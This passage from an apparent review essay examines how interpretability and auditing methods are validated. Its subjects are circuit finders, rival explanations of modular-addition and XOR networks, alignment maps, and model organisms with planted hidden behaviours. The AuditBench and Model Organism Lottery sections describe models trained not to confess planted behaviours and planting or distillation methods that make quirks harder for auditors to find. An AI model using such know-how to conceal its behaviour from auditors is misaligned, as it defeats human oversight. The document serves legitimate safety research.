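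Interpretability researchers could try something similar, though Roy and Sinclair do not suggest it. They could run a circuit finder on a trained network and treat the resulting circuit as a hypothesis. They would then train the network further until it followed this circuit, while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Finally, they could run the circuit finder on the new network and score it against the known circuit. If the two networks were close enough, the score might indicate how accurate the circuit finder was on the original.

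The tool could repeat its own mistake. If it missed the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the researchers would train those heads to do nothing, the tool would correctly leave them out, and it would get a perfect score despite having missed them in the original network. A large change is a warning sign, as with the source term for the faulty heat program. If the training had to alter the network a great deal to silence the backup heads, the new network would not be close to the original.

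Researchers would first have to decide how to measure the closeness of two networks. A small change in the weights could greatly change the algorithm, and networks with identical outputs can use different algorithms. Roy and Sinclair acknowledge that they still need a more rigorous measure of closeness for their equations. But they have a reason to expect similar errors, because the program applies nearly the same operations to nearly the same solution in both runs. Nobody has shown that a circuit finder makes similar errors on similar networks.

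## Does a trained network have one algorithm to find?

Researchers who plant an algorithm in a network know what an interpretability tool should find. When they then apply the tool to a trained network, they usually assume that this network also has one algorithm, which the tool will either find or miss. That assumption is questionable even in networks far smaller than any language model.

### Addition on a clock face

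Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In general, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in 2023 and worked out an algorithm from their weights and activations. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise what they found. The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/n, and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying sines and cosines:

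cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. On a single circle of 59 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.994. The networks therefore used between three and eight frequencies. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so adding up the scores across frequencies makes the right answer stand out. Nanda and colleagues supported this account with ablations, and the algorithm later became known as the clock.

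Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that a small change to the network produced a different algorithm. They made the attention uniform, so that a head gives every position the same weight and can only average what it reads. The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint. On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2. The direction of 1 also doubles to 2, so midpoints in two opposite slices of the dial lead to the same answer, and Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm the pizza. Its score for an answer c, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give it in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, is

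|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. For example, the midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre of the dial, which has no direction, so the network needs its other frequencies to get the answer. The clock's score has no such factor. The pizza avoids multiplying the inputs and needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. According to McCracken and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms in the same network.

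McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5. In a trained network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the groups for different frequencies have only the right answer in common. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of n, and found this in networks of several designs. In networks without attention, they could also replace the units with fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy.

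Seven months later, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Within the group of units for one frequency, both networks arranged the pairs of inputs in the flat disc that averaging would produce. Both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the sign of a pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs differed slightly but were much more like each other than like a third design that joins the two inputs end to end. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

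If they are right, researchers accepted an incorrect description of a very small network for more than two years, even though ablations had supported it. Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained to combine permutations. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team found an algorithm based on group representations in such networks, while another team examined networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. These disputes show that the right answer is hard to establish, but there may still be one. Much of the description is also secure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which the network arranged the numbers in a circle.

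### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even if a researcher could check every candidate. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, and the paper applies the term to explanations. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This network is small enough to search exhaustively.

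They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each possible circuit and running what was left, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read the units in each circuit as logic gates. For instance, a unit that adds the two inputs outputs 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. This unit is an OR gate if the threshold for true is 0.5, and an AND gate if it is 1.5. A reading counted only if it was consistent with the readings of the units before it. The average circuit still had about 536 valid readings, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

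They also started from the other end, with two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, they searched for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values and tested these groups by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 ways to assign the values to groups such that every swap had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

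As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one valid reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare units, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

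The circuit counts make the problem look worse than it is. If a network contains two copies of an XOR circuit, each sufficient alone, both pass the test. They are not rival explanations, because the correct account is that the network has two copies. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra unit is also counted as a separate perfect circuit. The test checks only whether a circuit can produce the right answers alone, so a circuit can pass even if the network doesn't rely on it.

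The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a test of what happens inside the network. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the question either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any component.

A planted network could have the same problem. If somebody trained a network to follow the first XOR algorithm, the second might also fit it perfectly, and a tool that returned the second would score lower even though its answer passes every available test. Gupta and colleagues checked that the networks in InterpBench follow the intended algorithms, but this doesn't rule out other algorithms that fit equally well.

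### When the map does the work

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers have to say which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. They often use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one of the new coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. DAS, one of the methods in MIB, learns an alignment map that must be a rotation.

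*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every input produces a different pattern of activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, the map can implement the algorithm itself, like a lookup table, and make the algorithm appear to be in the network. The map identifies the input from its activations, computes the value the algorithm's variable should have, and after the swap returns activations that make the network give the predicted answer.

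Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained flexible maps in practice. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. They could align it perfectly with language models whose weights were still random and, less accurately, with small trained models that cannot do the task. They measured this on held-out examples, so the maps had not merely memorised their training examples. In a task that compares pairs of objects, however, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map they tried, which they attribute to the map still being too small.

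Rotations gave a much more sensible result. In the indirect-object task, they achieved near-perfect alignment only for a fully trained model, and their success rose with the model's accuracy. This supports the reply that researchers should restrict the map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same difficulty decades ago, arguing that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't settle which maps to permit. They note that a rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network trained to compare pairs of objects, and that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.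 But small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so banning non-linear maps could make researchers miss a real algorithm.

Even linear maps can create a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, combine two unrelated directions in the activations. Imagine a network that adds two-digit numbers. One coordinate, c, is 1 if the units digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but nothing later in the network reads it. Another, s, is normally 0, and pushing it down lowers the answer by ten. A researcher's map replaces them with

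u = c, v = s − c

For 27 + 64, which has a carry, u is 1 and v is −1. For 18 + 11, which has none, u is −1. If we put this second u into the first sum and convert back, s = u + v becomes −2, and the answer drops from 91 to 81. The carry algorithm predicts this change, even though the network never connects c with s.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature in Llama-3.1 8B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. This map located the carry, which DAS had difficulty doing in MIB. But removing the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.1%. The directions may matter slightly, and other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss, but the model clearly doesn't depend on them for most carries. A benchmark that scores only the swaps would still have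 ranked the new map above DAS.

An alignment test therefore always tests an algorithm and a map together, much as Duhem said that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments. Restricting the map reduces the risk of a false match but does not remove it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, even a rotation can produce a parasite feature. A perfect match can also fail to show where a variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under interventions without anyone knowing which part of one corresponds to which variable of the other.

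### Networks without a short algorithm

So far the problem has been too many algorithms, but a network might also have none worth writing down. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes two puzzles that tested this. For each, Casper wrote a labelling rule, trained a small network on it, and invited others to recover the rule from the network.

The first network labeled images of handwritten digits 1 if they were very similar to or very different from one particular image, and 0 otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for that image and for its opposite, and they recovered the rule.

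The second network, a one-layer transformer, classified pairs of numbers by a more awkward rule. The rule adds and subtracts points depending on which side of certain curves the pair falls, and on the remainder when x¹·⁵, rounded down, is divided by 8. For example, it labels (16, 50) as 0 and (17, 50) as 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network did almost all of its computation in its embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each number. The MLP added a simple function, and attention contributed very little. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from this network.

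The network seemed to label a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. It made mistakes only near the rule's curved boundaries, which suggests that it never learned the formulas behind them. Casper accepted the solution, with reservations, because it explained the network well. A grader who compared the solution with the labelling rule would have failed it. Although the rule fully describes how Casper produced the labels, it can't be used as an answer key for how the network assigns them.

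Casper takes this as evidence that neural networks generally don't learn programs, and expects efforts to explain realistic networks in detail to make limited progress. Two toy networks can't support such a broad conclusion, especially as the first did learn something close to its rule. Bakalova and colleagues translated trained transformers back into RASP, and recovered short programs from small transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in training. Interpolating between training examples would not have been enough for those inputs, so these networks had more need of a general procedure. Casper's second network only had to label pairs from a fixed grid, which it could do without one.

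The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a set of harder cases called *AlgZoo*, which contains recurrent networks and transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it. By comparison, GPT-2 small has more than 100 million parameters.

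ARC's failure has at least two possible explanations. The 432-parameter network may follow a neat algorithm that nobody has thought of, or its behaviour may come from many small adjustments that no short description captures. Without an answer key, the researchers can't tell which. If the second is right, tests on compiled networks will miss the difficulty, because every compiled network has a short program by construction.

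### Letting rival explanations compete

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, keep every candidate explanation that fits the observations instead of trying to find the one correct explanation. They run an experiment on which the candidates disagree, discard those that predicted the wrong result, and repeat until no permitted experiment could make the remaining candidates disagree by more than 0.05. If the original candidates included a true description of the network, every remaining candidate then predicts the network's behaviour to within 0.05 in every permitted experiment.

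They tried this on networks that take three coloured digits as input. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the left of the other two digits, and otherwise the right. The network should output 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the images available to the auditor, large digits are nearly always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that relies on colour gives the same answers as one that relies on shape. The permitted experiments are changing a digit's colour and replacing a small digit with a large one or vice versa. In a separate "white-box" test, the auditor can also set the network's internal value for the pointer.

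Nine of the 18 networks were trained normally, with colour matching size always, 90% of the time or half the time. Six were planted, with a known random mixture of shape and colour determining how each digit registers. The last three had a bypass. They contained the usual internal value for the pointer but used a separate part of the network to choose between the other digits. The table gives averages for experiments that changed a colour by at most half the scale from green to red.

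| Networks | Accuracy on new images | Experiments needed | Correct certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, colour always matches size | 100.0% | 7.6 | 100% |
| Trained, matches 90% of the time | 99.5% | 13.4 | 100% |
| Trained, matches half the time | 98.7% | 21.1 | 100% |
| Planted | 99.2% | 13.0 | 98% |
| Bypass, changes to the image only | 100.0% | 7.9 | 100% |
| Bypass, with white-box changes | 100.0% | 7.9 | 63% |

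The networks in the first row had perfect accuracy because they had learned to use colour. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images, a description based on shape gave wrong predictions in 32% of the experiments, which ordinary test images could not have revealed.

The planted networks were a fair guide to how reliable the certificates would be for the trained ones, but a poorer guide to the number of experiments needed, which for trained networks ranged from 7.6 to 21.1 depending on the training data. The comparison is also easier than it would be for a language model, because Khanzadeh and colleagues built both kinds of network to the same plan. Each digit has a separate part of the network that ends in a single unit, so the auditor already knew where to look. They acknowledge that in a network whose representations are spread over many units, the auditor would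 first have to learn an alignment, which brings back the problem of the map.

The bypass networks show how the procedure can fail when no candidate is right. Every candidate wrongly predicted that changing the pointer's internal value would change the network's choice. Because they all made the same prediction, the procedure never tested it. When a wider range of white-box changes was allowed, 97% of the runs ended in a worthless certificate. Twenty further experiments chosen at random exposed 69% of these. A tester who plants only networks that fit the method's assumptions would never see this failure.

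### What would make an explanation correct?

Two explanations can both be true if they differ only in their level of detail. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of linked points. Two programs can both carry it out while storing their data differently. Similarly, the pizza algorithm could be one way of carrying out the approximate remainder algorithm, so a network could follow both. Yip and colleagues point out a gap in the pizza explanation. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the MLP's outputs for all possible inputs, but did not explain how the MLP produces them.

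This defence doesn't reconcile the clock with the pizza, because they are at the same level and predict different scores. If the network's confidence falls when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the clock is wrong. The defence also doesn't cover the results of Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They offer another comparison, with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but predict the same results in every experiment. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Two explanations of a network could be equivalent in this sense, but researchers would have to show that they make the same predictions on more than the swaps used to find them. The parasite feature in Llama gave the same results as the carry algorithm on swaps, but different results when the researchers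 removed its two directions.

Researchers could therefore call an explanation correct if it predicts, at a stated level of detail, what the network does over a stated range of inputs and interventions. They would also have to state which maps they allow and check the predictions on interventions that weren't used to find the explanation. Several explanations could pass. As Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, this would matter little to someone who wants to predict or control the network within that range. But the explanations may disagree outside the range, so having several would matter more to someone who wants to know what the network will do there.

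Prediction may not be the only standard. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm without it fits slightly worse, but it lets us say that the network is wrong about that pair, which may be the more useful explanation. If so, a score based only on fit could favour the less useful algorithm.

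Under this definition, the answer key for a planted test would have to accept any explanation that makes the same predictions as the planted algorithm at the chosen level, instead of a single list of components. A tool that returned the other formula for XOR could then get full marks. The tester would also need to search the planted network for such alternatives before scoring any tool, which Méloux and colleagues could do exhaustively only for networks with a handful of units.

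## Does the way a behaviour is planted decide whether it is found?

Rival explanations are less of a problem when the tester plants a behaviour instead of an algorithm. If the tester has trained a language model to recommend Italian food, a method that reports a preference for Italian food is right, whatever goes on inside the model. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. They usually make one by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. There are several ways to fine-tune a model to show the same behaviour, and the scores of interpretability methods depend on which one is used.

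### Auditing games

In an auditing game, people search a model for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to seek high ratings from the automated judges used in language-model training. Three of the four teams found this objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. People can't play again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine.

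Each AuditBench model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Many models then confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. A milder version of this training used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and a stricter one also penalised confessions.

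The auditor could chat with a model, usually with one extra tool, and then had ten guesses. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training (the easiest group), but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stricter training (the hardest). The best tool had a helper model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. It raised success to 86.6% in the easiest group. In the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped in the easiest group, averaging 46.9% against 40.2% without them, but slightly lowered success in both groups with the stricter training.

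The best tool may have succeeded partly because of how the behaviours were planted. It prompts models to write plain text, which is what the document-trained models had learned from. Another tool made models write the user's side of a conversation. One model, trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, wrote messages in which the user claimed to work for Anthropic. This exposed the training data and led the auditor to the answer. A model that acquired the same favouritism in some other way might not produce such messages. Planting a solution in a puzzle can similarly leave clues that a naturally occurring puzzle lacks.

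AuditBench doesn't show how much of the difference between groups is due to the planting method, because its models also differ in how often they show their behaviours.

### Traces of narrow training

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, describe a planted test that turned out too easy. Slocum trained models on documents containing false facts, hoping to test auditing methods on them. The models brought up these facts in mostly unrelated conversations, and their activations contained signs of the facts before anyone asked a relevant question. New models trained on a mixture of these documents and ordinary text still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent.

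Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this effect in 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

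This difference often reveals the topic of the training. One model had been trained to express a love of cats. When Minder and colleagues added a multiple of δ to its activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the text included a "cozy cat coffee". An auditor that received such clues and could send five prompts to the models identified the general topic for 91% of the organisms. An auditor with 50 prompts but no clues identified it for 39%.

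Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lies along δ with its value from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text in all three models tested and improved predictions of unrelated text in two. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. They found little or no trace in models given only broad chat training, so a method that relies on δ may do well on model organisms and find nothing in an ordinary model.

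### Planting one quirk in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the planting method itself by using several methods to plant the same behaviour at about the same strength. They chose three harmless quirks:

- The model believes eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F.
- It favours Italian dishes when discussing food.
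- It mentions submarines when discussing military matters.

They planted each quirk in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. For six of the seven methods, they trained a finished chat model on one of three kinds of data, alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. The three kinds were conversations that show the quirk, documents that express it indirectly, and pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to the other. In the baking pairs, the two answers differed only in the false fact.

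The seventh method, integrated DPO, adds no separate training stage. OLMo's developers had published the roughly 378,000 answer pairs from its original DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added pairs so that up to 2.5% of the data carried the quirk, then ran that stage again to approximate what would have happened if the original data had contained the quirk. Gemma's data are not public, so they gave Gemma an extra DPO stage based on OLMo's data.

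Three quirks, two base models and seven methods make 42 models. Fourteen more repeat the OLMo baking models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat OLMo submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

A model that mentions submarines in every answer is probably easier to audit than one that rarely does. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until all versions of a quirk appeared in about the same share of answers to 435 relevant prompts. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the integrated version. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in at most 1% of answers. An auditor that read only ordinary answers to unrelated prompts usually couldn't guess the quirk. It did too well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, however, so the main results leave out the document-trained submarine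 models.

If a method finds the quirk in one version but not in another, the difference is therefore unlikely to come from how often the model shows the quirk. However, the comparison is still between whole training recipes, which also differ in how many examples they use. To reach the same quirk strength, the OLMo submarine models needed 368 examples with unmixed DPO, 3,040 with mixed conversations and about 385,000 with integrated DPO.

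### Four ways to read a difference

Szablewski and colleagues tested four interpretability methods, mainly on differences between a quirky model's activations and those of an ancestor without the quirk.

After its last layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a logit for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer, or to a difference between activations. If "submarine" and "naval" get the highest logits, the activation probably has something to do with submarines. The score is the total probability of the quirk-related tokens among the top 100.

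Early layers may represent information differently from the last one, which makes the logit lens less reliable there. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a second matrix, J, which estimates how a small change in the earlier layer affects the last layer, averaged over many texts:

Logit lens: W h

Jacobian lens: W J h

At the last layer, the two lenses are the same.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers prompts such as "Tell me a story." A language model then compares the steered and unsteered answers and guesses the quirk. A second language model grades the guess from 1 to 5.

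An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a model that helps a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the game and the word. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. This was less of a risk in the lottery study, because the oracle received activations from texts unrelated to the quirks. False alarms were rare, and almost all came from one text about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

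For steering and oracles, the language model that guesses the quirk isn't told what it is, whereas the judge for the two lenses is told and only has to decide which tokens are relevant. A high lens score is therefore evidence that a trace exists, but an auditor who didn't know what to look for might still miss it.

### The same behaviour, very different scores

The table gives results for two of the quirks in OLMo. The behaviour columns give the share of answers that show the quirk, and the lens columns give the logit lens score from the best of three layers.

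| Planting method | Baking: behaviour | Baking: lens | Submarines: behaviour | Submarines: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 0.20% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 29.7% | 0.03% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 28.5% | 0.07% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 29.0% | 0.01% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 30.6% | 0.04% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | left out | left out |
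| Documents, unmixed | 23.4% | 2.4% | left out | left out |

The submarine models mention submarines about equally often, but the lens score is 20 times as high for the model trained on unmixed conversations as for the one trained with integrated DPO. For baking, training on conversations left almost no trace, and the two document-trained models had the highest scores even though they showed the quirk least often. The smallest numbers in the table may be noise.

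The overfitting explanation could account for some of this pattern, although Szablewski and colleagues don't argue this. A constant bias towards submarines helps a model predict answers that bring up submarines unprompted. A bias towards cakes helps it predict documents about cakes, but hardly helps with answers to questions that already mention cakes. The Italian-food models fit this explanation less well. Their training conversations also brought up Italian dishes unprompted, yet the models' lens scores were only about 0.1%, possibly because the models showed the quirk in only about one answer in ten.

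Integrated DPO usually made quirks harder to find. With oracles and steering, the integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score for essentially every quirk and base model. The one exception with the logit lens was the Italian-food quirk, for which the integrated version scored highest. But that score, 2.4%, came from a layer where Szablewski and colleagues found no signal above the noise for this quirk.

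Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students" on answers written by the quirky models, a technique called distillation. Each student's base model differed from its teacher's, because a student with the same base can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They again matched the strength of the behaviour for the students of trained teachers. Activation oracles found the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the trained models and 16.3% for these students.

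The oracles' success rate on students depended heavily on how the teacher was trained. It was 28.9% for teachers trained on conversations, 21.7% for those trained on documents and 5.6% for those trained with DPO. The oracles succeeded even less often on students of ordinary DPO teachers (6.0%) than on the integrated models (10.8%). Szablewski and colleagues suggest that data written to plant a quirk have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the teacher. The student's training data, by contrast, show the quirk only in the teacher's usual way of writing.

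Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, however. Some teachers were instructed to show the quirk rather than trained to, and oracles did unusually well on their students. These results are hard to interpret because the instructed teachers and some of their students showed the quirk on unrelated prompts more often than the other models did.

### Mixing, training order and base model

Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo by Szablewski and colleagues, the oracle became substantially less accurate in two, became substantially more accurate in two, and stayed about the same in four. This conflicts with the results of Minder and colleagues, who found that a tenth of the proportion of unrelated text was enough to weaken the traces.

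The two studies may conflict partly because Minder and colleagues did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant. They kept the number of quirk documents fixed and added other text, which also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, by a large amount in one model and less in the other two. Some of the reduction in the trace may therefore have come from a weaker quirk. The studies also used different training data and measured activations on different texts, which may also explain some of the conflict.

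Changing the order of the training data made little difference to the baking models, so the large gaps between planting methods are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. But the baking quirk was hard to find in general, and Szablewski and colleagues did not repeat the check on a quirk that was easier to find.

The method used to produce the training data mattered more. The submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than the originals, and the planting methods ranked differently. Rankings also changed between quirks and sometimes between base models. They were similar in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but not for baking. So no planting method can serve as a standard "hard" or "easy" case for every interpretability method.

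Most of the successes depended on comparing the quirky model with its ancestor. The oracle's accuracy varied greatly across the Italian-food versions when it was given this comparison, but was roughly constant when it was given only the quirky model's activations. An auditor of a real model often has no earlier version known to be free of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did poorly even with the comparison: their results rose above the noise on unrelated prompts for only one of 12 models.

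### Planting can also damage the model

Two models that show a quirk equally often can differ in other ways. In *The model organism lottery*, an online summary of the first version of their work, Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that a single behaviour rate probably doesn't capture everything.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for such differences in 19 of the OLMo models. Two of the models made false baking claims at the same rate, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other got stuck repeating itself. The logit lens found more quirk-related tokens in the model that answered normally. Across all 19 models, the logit lens's success correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge (0.76) and a test of conversation (0.61).

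Minder and colleagues worry that planting makes quirks too easy to find. These correlations suggest that it can also make them too hard to find by damaging the model, though with 19 models and three quirks they don't establish that damage was the cause. In a separate set of models with planted medical biases, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about a bias about race in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about one about gender in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

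Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over training on example answers, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also recommend moving the finished model part of the way back to the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

One model's bias about patients' age stayed about as strong as before at q = 0.8 but weakened at lower values. Moving towards the original also restored medical accuracy and made the model's written reasoning more natural.

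They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. The medical models had almost no readable traces in their activations before mixing, so there was nothing for it to fix. Mixing did change their style, with 11.1% of their reasoning using bullet lists afterwards, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Developers may therefore need to check each model for both traces and damage instead of relying on one recipe.

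### Is the harder test the more realistic one?

Integrated DPO resembles real training more closely than a separate stage of quirk data does, and it often gave lower scores. But these scores are not necessarily realistic, since Szablewski and colleagues changed only one stage of training and still expect fully realistic methods to give different results. They predict, but have not tested, that quirks planted earlier would be harder to find. Students of DPO-trained teachers are even harder for activation oracles to read, but that doesn't show that these students are more realistic, since a damaged model can also be hard to read.

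The models and quirks are also simple. A billion-parameter model is probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a liking for Italian food involves no concealment. AuditBench covers more worrying behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model and also found large differences between planting methods, but it did not match the strength of the behaviour across methods. Nobody has yet combined such matching with a larger model and more worrying behaviours.

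Cloud and Slocum give three reasons not to dismiss narrowly trained models. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so a method that works on such models is directly useful. Leading models' later training is also much narrower than their initial training on internet text. Finally, a scheming model might represent its schemes internally even in unrelated situations, in which case a prominent trace would be realistic.

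Model organisms also let researchers find out when they are wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists finding a model organism's hidden goal among the tasks that can stop researchers from fooling themselves. In the lottery study, for example, the weaknesses of all four methods were visible because the quirks were known.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on models whose behaviours were planted in many different ways, and not drawing conclusions from any one way alone. Developers should match how strongly the models show a behaviour and report how often they show it. They should include models distilled from DPO-trained teachers and, where possible, integrated models. Training an integrated model took about four hours on four high-end processors, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on one, so distillation is a more practical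 way for most teams to add difficult cases.

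## How can a method be validated on a network nobody designed?

A researcher who planted a behaviour in a model can tell whether an auditor's guess is right. For a model shaped only by ordinary training, nobody has a known answer to check against, so an explanation needs other evidence. Engineers have the same problem when they ask whether their equations describe a real object, and they run validation experiments to address it.

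### What engineers mean by a validation experiment

Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish validation experiments, which measure how accurately a computer model predicts, from most other experiments, which aim to discover something about nature, improve a mathematical model or test a product. In a validation experiment, the people who run the computer model use it to decide where the gauges should go, and the experimenters record whatever it needs as input, such as the temperature at each end of a bar. The two groups plan the experiment together but obtain their results independently.

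Suppose we test the equation for the heated bar against repeated measurements, which put the temperature in the middle at 36.70 degrees, with an uncertainty of 0.10. On a fine grid, the program gives 37.27 degrees, with a numerical error of less than 0.01. The difference of 0.57 degrees is much larger than the measurement uncertainty or the numerical error, so the equation probably leaves something out, such as heat lost through the sides. The ten-cell run came closer to the measured temperature only because of its numerical error. Oberkampf and colleagues hold that any conclusion about validity requires an estimate of the numerical error.

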